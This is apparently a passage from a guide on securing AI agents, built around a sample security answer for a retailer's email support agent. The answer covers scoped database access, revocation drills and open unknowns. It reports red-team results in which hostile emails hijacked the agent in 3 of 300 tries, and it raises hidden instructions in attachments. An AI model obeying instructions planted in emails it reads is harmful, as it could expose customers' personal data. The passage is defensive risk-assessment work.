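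The two sides disagree less if the list starts with the things worth protecting. The retailer may have hundreds of agents but only a handful of databases with customer data, one payment system and one mail server. It can list all of these, restrict access to each, and record every refusal. The refusals will reveal some of the missing agents and can also be used as another discovery method in the coverage estimate. The retailer can start before it has found every agent, but it needs the full record for any agent it allows through.

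### A sample answer for the support agent

The retailer's director has asked whether a stranger could steal the customer list by writing to the support address. After the changes, the security team might answer as follows.

**Support agent: security answer, 1 December 2026**

As far as the team can establish, the system is not secure. A stranger could still obtain the names, addresses, phone numbers and orders of customers with open tickets, usually about 40 people at a time and possibly about 640 over a month.

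| What the team claims | Evidence | When the claim expires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's key can read only customers with open tickets, and cannot change any record | The database rule, and 50 failed attempts to read or change other records with the key | When anyone changes the rule or the key's permissions |
| The agent can only look up a customer, search the help articles and send an email | The live tool list and the agent's settings, which the team read on 1 December | When anyone adds or changes a tool |
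| The team can revoke the key in 20 minutes and name the affected customers within 3 hours | One drill, on a weekday afternoon | After six months, or when another program starts using the key |

The team does not claim that the model reliably resists hostile emails. Testers took control of the agent with 3 of 300 hostile emails, and a persistent attacker should expect to succeed. The provider can also replace the model without notice, so this result may already be out of date.

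*What the team does not know.*

- Which suppliers handle the emails after they reach the model provider. The team asked on 12 November and has had no reply.
- Whether hidden instructions in attachments work better than the plain text that the testers sent.
- How often an attacker could open a ticket in another customer's name. The mail server rejects many forged addresses, but some customers' mail services don't let it check.
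- Whether any of the roughly 20 agents that the retailer has probably not found can also read the customer database.

*Decision and expiry.* The customer support manager owns the agent, accepts the remaining risk to customers with open tickets, and can switch the agent off. The whole answer expires on 1 March 2027, or sooner if more than 100 tickets are open at once.
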